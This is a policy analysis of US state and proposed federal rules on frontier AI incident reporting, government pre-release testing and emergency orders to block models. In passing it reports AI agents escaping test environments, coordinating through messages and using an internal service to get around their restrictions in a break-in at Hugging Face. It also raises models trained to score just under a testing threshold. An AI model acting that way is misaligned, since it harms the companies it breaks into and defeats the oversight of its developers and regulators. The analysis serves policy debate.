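SB 53 has two other provisions that could help legislators. It protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. It also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. A company that misled members of Congress in a closed briefing might therefore be breaking California law, even if the briefing was too informal to be covered by the federal law on lying to Congress.

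### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) therefore lists the same critical safety incidents as SB 53, with the same condition about death or injury.

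New York gives developers less time. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Large developers pay for the new office.

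Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028, a year after the rest.

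AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. From January, a developer could have to report the same incident to four offices in three states. Each law lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved, but no federal incident-reporting rule exists yet.

### The FRONTIER Act

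H.R. 9925, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create one. The bill is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It covers models above the same computing threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations. The bill's text misprints this as 10 multiplied by 26, or 260 operations, which almost any computer program would exceed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan gives the intended figure.

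The bill has three tiers of developers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year, register and report risks from internal use |
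| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside verifier |

The spending test would reach some well-funded laboratories that the states' revenue test misses. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under California's law. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

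The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the state laws, but adds help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. It doesn't define "cyber weapon", so it is unclear whether one working exploit would qualify. The bill also drops the condition that stolen weights or loss of control must cause death or injury. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

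| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Bill |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
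| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can face the penalty | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | All frontier developers |

Because the bill's penalty applies daily, a large developer that filed an incident report ten days late could owe up to $10 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

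The bill would also make it harder to hide embarrassing information through redactions. Developers could still redact trade secrets, security details and some other sensitive material from their public reports, as they can under the state laws, but they would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. SB 53 only requires them to keep one for five years. A developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone its public report if it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the release. This would suit staged access, because officials could read the risk assessment while only selected users had the model.

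Congress would still learn very little about particular incidents. The Under Secretary would send it anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028. Members would hear within three days if the department issued an emergency order against a model, but they would still depend on letters, briefings and the news for other incidents.

### A model that finds flaws but stays in-house

Suppose a large developer trains a new model in January and gives it only to its own engineers. Within a week, the model finds 2,000 unknown flaws in widely used software. Nobody has stolen the model, and it follows the engineers' instructions.

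None of the four texts requires the developer to file an incident report, because nothing has gone wrong. It also doesn't have to publish a report on the model until outsiders get access. Its only report to the government would be the regular summary of risks from internal use. If it had filed one the day before the discovery, the next might not be due until April.

A three-month delay could use up half the time defenders have to prepare, if open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The summary might also leave out the discovery. Under the state laws, a developer could decide that a model that only reports flaws to engineers poses no catastrophic risk, because it isn't attacking anything. The FRONTIER Act's reference to cyber weapons makes this harder to argue, but the bill has no deadline for reporting a new capability.

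Under these laws, the developer could also keep all 2,000 flaws to itself, though a responsible company would report them to the software makers, as Anthropic does. Congress could require large developers to publish a disclosure policy and say how many flaws they have confirmed, reported and seen fixed. A strict duty to report every flaw immediately would be a bad solution because it could overwhelm volunteer maintainers with unconfirmed reports.

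### Stolen weights

In the next case, a thief copies a model's weights on a Monday and the developer finds out on Tuesday. The theft hasn't hurt anyone yet.

California, New York and Illinois don't require the developer to report the theft. The rule about imminent danger doesn't help much, because it applies only to a critical safety incident, and the theft doesn't become one until it has caused a death or injury. If the model was stolen in January and used in June to shut down a hospital, and a patient died, the developer would then have to report the theft, provided it learned of the connection. By that time investigators would have lost five months.

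SB 53's section on employees uses a broader definition that also covers the theft of weights if it leads to property damage or loss. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model's theft within 72 hours. This is its clearest improvement on the state laws, since the government could start looking for the thief before anyone used the model in an attack. But the report would go to the Commerce Department, and the bill doesn't require the department to alert CISA, the NSA or other developers that the same thief might target. It also requires the Under Secretary to limit access to the report to people with a specific need to know. That protects the developer's secrets but could discourage officials from sharing a warning.

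Distillation lets a competitor copy a model's abilities without accessing its weights, so neither the bill nor the state laws would clearly cover it.

### An agent that leaves its test environment

Finally, suppose an agent escapes its test environment, enters a software company's servers and copies some customer records, but causes no physical injury. The state laws don't require the developer to report this either, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

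In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. At a California hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes and that none of them had to be reported under the law.

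Deception counts under the definition only if it is aimed at the developer and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that OpenAI's agents met this part of the definition, since they left each other messages and used an internal service to get around their restrictions, but California's officials evidently did not think the incident qualified.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the term. The report would not have come much sooner than the public announcement, which OpenAI made a day after linking the break-in to its agents, well within the bill's 72-hour deadline. The bill might have made more difference in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. A report then would have come about six weeks before the break-in, and the Commerce Department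 could have asked whether the test environment was safe. But the team would first have had to recognise the incident as reportable.

The deadline wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's April break-in any sooner either, because the reporting period starts when a developer learns of an incident, which Anthropic didn't do until July. The bill requires large developers to have procedures for identifying incidents, so a good auditor might have noticed that nobody was checking for them.

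None of the four texts requires the developer to tell the company whose records the agent copied, so that company might never find out. State data-breach laws generally require the business that holds customers' data to notify them, but it can't do so if it hasn't noticed the break-in. Requiring developers to notify the victim promptly would close this gap. Anthropic notified its victims voluntarily in July, which suggests that such a rule is practical.

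### How serious should an incident be?

Legislators had some reason to write a narrow definition. Developers run huge numbers of tests, and agents often try things they shouldn't. If developers had to report every blocked attempt to reach the internet, a state office could spend most of its time reading about minor failures. The FRONTIER Act may be too broad in this respect. It covers any "unauthorized access" to the weights, which could include an engineer briefly opening the wrong folder.

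But the condition about death or injury is much too strict for cyberattacks, which mostly steal data or disrupt services. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face break-in shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. A reasonable threshold would be any theft of weights or any case in which an agent enters someone else's system without permission. That would cover the serious cases from the summer without requiring a report each time a sandbox worked as intended.

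After the incident, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in the change, since it had already disclosed its own break-in and a stricter law would also bind its competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied the condition that excluded the summer's incidents.

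A broader duty could also make companies more reluctant to look for incidents, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't stop officials or victims from using a report against the developer. The American aviation regulator has dealt with a similar problem by offering leniency. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

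The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" could still lead to a lawsuit, since California's obligations are older than the bill. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and rules for their own purchases.

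Developers would benefit from one definition and one deadline. For stolen weights and escaped agents, the public would probably also be better off, because the federal duty is much stronger than the state ones. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, so they would have some power to act if the Commerce Department neglected the law.

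However, states would lose the ability to fix gaps. The ban on state incident-reporting rules covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only frontier models. If a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations proved dangerous, a state could not require its developer to report an escape. The federal ban on false statements is also narrower than California's. It covers only statements that a developer knowingly makes in its published reports on models, so it would not cover a misleading remark in a closed briefing.

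The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a way to report incidents, but it doesn't delay the section that overrides state law. Developers could therefore be free of the state duties for up to six months before the federal system was ready. Congress could easily avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal office starts accepting reports. The Act has no whistleblower protections, but its section on state law doesn't mention whistleblower protections either, so those in California and Illinois would probably survive.

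Congress has to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, a member of the next Congress will have to introduce it again.

### Getting warnings to defenders

None of these laws ensures that a warning about a new capability reaches people who can act on it. In 2024 the think tank IAPS proposed a system to do this, which it called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A developer, outside tester or agency that discovers a worrying capability would report it to a single government coordinator. The coordinator would decide which reports matter and pass them to groups of defenders in government and industry, so they could prepare before the capability spread.

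Power, water and healthcare companies were underrepresented among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and a coordinator could have warned those companies in April 2026. It could also have made sure that CISA and the NSA received the same information at the same time.

The coordinator would need skilled staff to judge the reports, and each additional recipient would increase the chance of a leak. An intelligence agency would have the expertise to serve as coordinator but might want to use a capability before warning others about it. CISA has the right mission but is short of staff. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could take on the role if Congress added a deadline for reporting major new capabilities and a duty to pass warnings on.

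Other proposals in Congress might fill some of these gaps. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a broad safety bill, the SAFE AI Act. Until the bill's wording is public, it is hard to predict how it would treat stolen weights or an escaped agent, because the result in California depended on a few words about death and injury. A Senate bill on the military's AI contractors would not cover developers that don't work for the Pentagon, which might include Anthropic while the Pentagon's designation stands.

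The House also has an information-sharing bill, H.R. 9914. Such laws usually protect companies that volunteer what they know. The law that Representative Thanedar wanted to extend last December, for example, protects companies that report cyberattacks. This kind of protection could encourage a developer to warn its competitors about a thief, but it would do less to get a report from a developer that wants to keep the theft of its model's weights secret.

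## Who tests a model before release, and must the developer agree?

No federal law requires a developer to let the government test an AI model before release. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government access, and the director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers. Members of Congress have proposed making outside testing compulsory, but Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

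Government testers don't always need the developer's permission. They can download an open-weight model once it is public, and CAISI has published evaluations of China's DeepSeek models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). They can also use a public service such as Claude like any other customer, but its safeguards will block many of their requests. Only the developer can switch off those safeguards or give testers access to a closed model before release.

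### What the June order set up

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities with a standard set of tests. They also had to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would fall outside this definition.

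The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is unclear about whether the director chooses the threshold, judges individual models or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that no outside expert could catch the director's mistakes.

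The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to secure critical infrastructure.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with the NSA, CISA and any willing companies. If five companies scan the hospital booking program with AI, its maker could get five reports of the same missing ownership check. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches are most urgent. This could save maintainers a lot of work, but a developer can still keep its findings to itself.

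The order bars using its testing section to create a compulsory licence for new models, but this gives developers only limited protection. The clause doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing export controls on Anthropic ten days later. It can't bind Congress either. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a mistaken designation.

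Law firms expected the scheme to be less voluntary in practice. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) warned that participation might become an industry norm. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and the export controls soon made this advice look sensible.

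### Thirty days before what?

Accounts of the order differ on when the 30 days end. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says they run before a model's public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also refers to previews before public release. Lawyers and lobbyists who analysed the text say the period ends when the first trusted partners get the model.

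The lawyers are right about the order, which gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The two versions mean the same thing only if a developer releases a model to everyone at once, without giving partners earlier access.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 April. If the government uses the full 30 days, the calendar looks like this:

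| Date | Under the order's text | Under the press version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Government gets the model | |
| 1 March | Trusted partners get the model | Trusted partners get the model |
| 16 March | | Government gets the model |
| 15 April | Public release | Public release |

Under the order's text, the government gets the model 30 days before any partner and 75 days before the public. Under the press version, partners get it 15 days before the government. Officials would then be unable to object to a partner before it could use the model, which was one of their worries about Mythos in June.

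The order sets no minimum period between partner access and public release. In this example, a software maker among the partners has 45 days to find and fix flaws in its software, but only because the developer chose to wait. A developer could release the model to the public on 2 March and still comply with the order.

The August framework may have changed when the 30 days start, but its text is secret, and press accounts refer only to a "pre-release" review.

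### The version Trump refused to sign

In early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not be able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The June order is close to this option.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order with technology executives on 21 May, but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). He signed the final version without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that this version was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

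The most important change was to the length of government access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the example above, the government would have received the model on 1 December with 90 days of access, or on 15 February with 14. The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three agencies must consult.

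Thirty days is a reasonable compromise if the tests are ready to run. Testers need time to try several computing budgets and set-ups. But 90 days would have used up much of the estimated lead of four to seven months over open-weight models, leaving defenders less time with the model before attackers had something similar.

### The confidential framework of August

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by its deadline, but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies at a staff-level meeting. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Nolan (2026) also names Google in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

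Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported just before the meeting that they had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if officials revised the draft after getting the comments.

According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. That is weaker evidence than a list of companies that have submitted models, which the government hasn't published. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

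The public knows the framework's contents only from anonymous sources. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports these main points:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
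- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they plan to release.

The order refers only to cyber capabilities, while the framework's "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. But the framework is narrower in another way, because the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

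Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access, which would restrict internal use for the first time. But "employees" could also mean government employees, which seems at least as likely because the order asks for protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model.

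Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to the version customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix problems. By then, the developer's staff may also have been using the model for months.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds, because a developer can't withdraw one after publishing its weights. The limits of a voluntary scheme explain the exclusion better. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. But this doesn't explain why American developers of open models can't volunteer for a review. Some of them told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

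### What Congress and the public were told

The order made the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government didn't have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving policymakers, researchers and allied governments to guess at them. Neither the European Union nor Britain would say whether it expected early access to models.

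On the day of the meeting, Senate Democrats complained that the administration's approach to AI was "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). People who usually disagree about regulation were also critical. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies could read would not work. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

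Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a thief could use a description of where the government keeps submitted models and how it guards them. But an attacker probably would not benefit from knowing how officials define a covered model or choose trusted partners, and a software company that wants to become a partner needs to know both. The White House could publish the definition and the selection process and keep the security procedures private.

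### Which agency should do the testing?

Before June, CAISI had a strong claim to the testing role. In May, its parent body, NIST, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. But the June order doesn't mention CAISI, and only requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. A week later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

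Supporters of a larger role for the NSA can cite its skill in attacking and defending networks and its knowledge of how foreign governments do both. It can also test a model on classified systems, as it did with Mythos. The objections are that the agency might want to keep some of the flaws secret for spying and that it rarely publishes its work. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

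CISA would be a natural choice if testing is meant to warn hospitals and utilities, because its job is to protect them. But it has lost about a third of its staff and would struggle to build a testing laboratory as well. The Treasury's prominent role is more surprising, and the order doesn't explain it, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been closely involved since April, when he called in bank chiefs about Mythos. Banks are obvious targets and the Treasury knows them well, but that is a better reason to share test results with the department than to let it design the tests.

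Senator Ted Budd suggested in his June letter that the NSA and CAISI work together and that CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that American businesses had learned about the security problems in DeepSeek's models from CAISI's published tests. His is probably the best of the proposals. Most useful tests don't require secrets, as the British AI Security Institute's public reports show, and the NSA could add the ones that do.

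Trump has since moved AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. In October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is not clear whether the force has any role in testing models. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds addressed their November letter about AI-enabled attacks to Clayton's office, which suggests that members of both parties now see the office as an important centre of AI policy.

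### Designs that don't depend on consent

Two bills would make outside examination compulsory for some developers, but they rely on very different examiners.

| | June order | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or developer | Officials from several agencies | A licensed private organisation | The Energy Department |
| Must the developer agree? | Yes | No, if it is in the top tier | No |
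| What decides who is covered | A secret capability threshold | Computing, revenue and AI spending | Computing |
| Status | In force | Bill | Bill |

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed to check AI developers. The arrangement resembles financial auditing. Private firms can pay higher salaries than the government and hire specialists faster, and licensing lets officials punish a firm that does poor work.

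As in auditing, the weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Very few companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so one with four clients could lose a quarter of its income by being strict with one of them. The government could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers to developers or limiting how long a developer can keep the same one.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department use research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors for the June order. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent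 of the companies than of the government.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the government itself to run the tests. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and are used to keeping secrets. The bill uses the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, including a model's code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

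This bill would give testers far more access than the June order does. With the weights, they could remove a model's refusals themselves instead of trusting the developer to do it. But every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so the government would need very good security. The bill's computing threshold could also miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which the order's capability threshold is meant to catch.

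In 2024, Cantwell introduced a softer bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. It would have given CAISI's predecessor a permanent basis in law but relied on voluntary standards. Such a law would have made it harder for the White House to sideline the centre this June, but a developer could still have refused a test.

In the White House safety commitments of 29 September, AI company executives agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Six companies signed the accord, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Because the commitments are voluntary,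 a company could ignore an auditor's bad report without breaking any law.

### Can a secret benchmark be fair?

A developer that can't see the benchmark can't predict whether its model will pass the threshold, so it may have to plan a release without knowing whether the government will want 30 days with the model first. The developer may also never learn about testers' mistakes, such as counting an exploit that only works with the target's protections switched off. Larger companies are likely to learn more through informal contact, because they meet officials more often.

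The order reduces this unfairness somewhat. A developer can ask for a determination while it is still building a model, and officials can share assessments with developers "as appropriate". While the scheme is voluntary, a developer that distrusts the benchmark can also, at least in theory, decline to take part. A secret threshold would be much harder to justify under a compulsory law, because companies would face penalties under a rule they couldn't read.

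Publishing everything would cause other problems. If the test used real, unpatched flaws, publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Old flaws are safer to publish, but developers may then train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. A developer that wanted to avoid a compulsory review might train its model to score just below the threshold.

But attackers would learn very little from the threshold itself. Developers already publish how well their models write exploits, so an attacker doesn't need a government rule to work out which model is best.

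The government could therefore publish the rule for which models are covered but keep the test questions secret. For example, the rule could cover any model that writes working exploits for at least 30 of 100 recently patched flaws, with a standard harness and a budget of $500 for each flaw. The rule would have to specify the harness and budget, since both can change a model's score a lot. Testers would keep the list of flaws private and replace it every few months. A developer could then build a similar test and get a good idea of its model's result in advance.

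Parts of the government already use both private test data and public tests. In July, NIST launched an evaluation platform that grades models on data it doesn't share elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes it as the first from a government partnership, apparently with CAISI under a new name. If officials can publish a test of dangerous chemistry, they can probably publish at least the rules of a hacking test.

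## When could a government block or withdraw a model?

Four proposals from 2026 would give the US government a specific legal power to block or withdraw an AI model, but none had become law by early December. They are the FRONTIER Act; a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar; a shutdown bill by Representative Ted Lieu; and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The first three would let officials block a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require them to persuade a judge first.

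| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Lieu bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model that officials judge unsafe | Emergencies, including loss of control | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | The government | Department of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Burden of proof | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | — | — | Commerce must convince the judge |
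| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | — | — | — |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court | Federal court | — | Higher federal court |
| Penalty for ignoring an order | Up to $10 million a day, and prison | — | Up to $20 million a day | Contempt of court |
| Status in December 2026 | House bill, not passed | Talks stalled in September | House bill, not passed | Discussion draft |

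A dash marks a point that press accounts of a proposal leave open.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, also allows narrower orders that restrict only certain users or uses, or that suspend a model only until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

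Suppose a licensed verifier finds that a very large developer's model can attack power stations and that its safeguards don't work. Counting from the day the Secretary serves an order, the process could look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −4 | The verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| −1 | The verifier's 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary run out |
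| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Developer's last day to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

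The Secretary could also act without a referral, which matters because only the largest developers would need a verifier. The Secretary needs only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists to issue a provisional order. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both steps if the risk is too urgent. The order must state the conditions for lifting it.

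At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, and the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. The provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision, so a decision before day 38 would end it early.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. In the example, the Secretary would have five days between the hearing decision and the deadline.

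The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The model would stay offline unless the judge suspended the order. Appeals would go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The bill has a serious gap, because courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one existed. A Secretary could take a model offline for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The shutdown of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown under this bill might never reach a court. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for its speech might not qualify for that exception,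 since it would be objecting to how the Secretary had used a valid power. Congress could close the gap by letting a judge review any order after two weeks.

### What would it cost to ignore an order?

A developer that ignored a provisional order for the full 45 days could owe up to $450 million, because the maximum penalty is $10 million per violation and each day counts as a new violation. If the developer broke the order in two separate ways throughout that period, it could owe up to $900 million.

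The fine would hurt some developers much more than others. A company at the bill's top revenue threshold, $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would be more than twice its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay. Its executives would probably be deterred more by the criminal penalties, which are up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violated an order.

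### Would the bill prevent another June directive?

Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could immediately challenge in court any other kind of order issued on that ground.

But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign intelligence service. The Commerce Secretary gave no reason in the June letter to Anthropic. In such cases, the court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, which is hard to prove if officials have written little down. The rule would be stronger if it covered every national security restriction on a frontier model.

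### The Senate draft

A draft bill by Senate Majority Leader Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a duty of care. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

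Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. This power could help officials who suspect a problem but lack the evidence for an emergency order, because the developer knows far more about its own model than they do.

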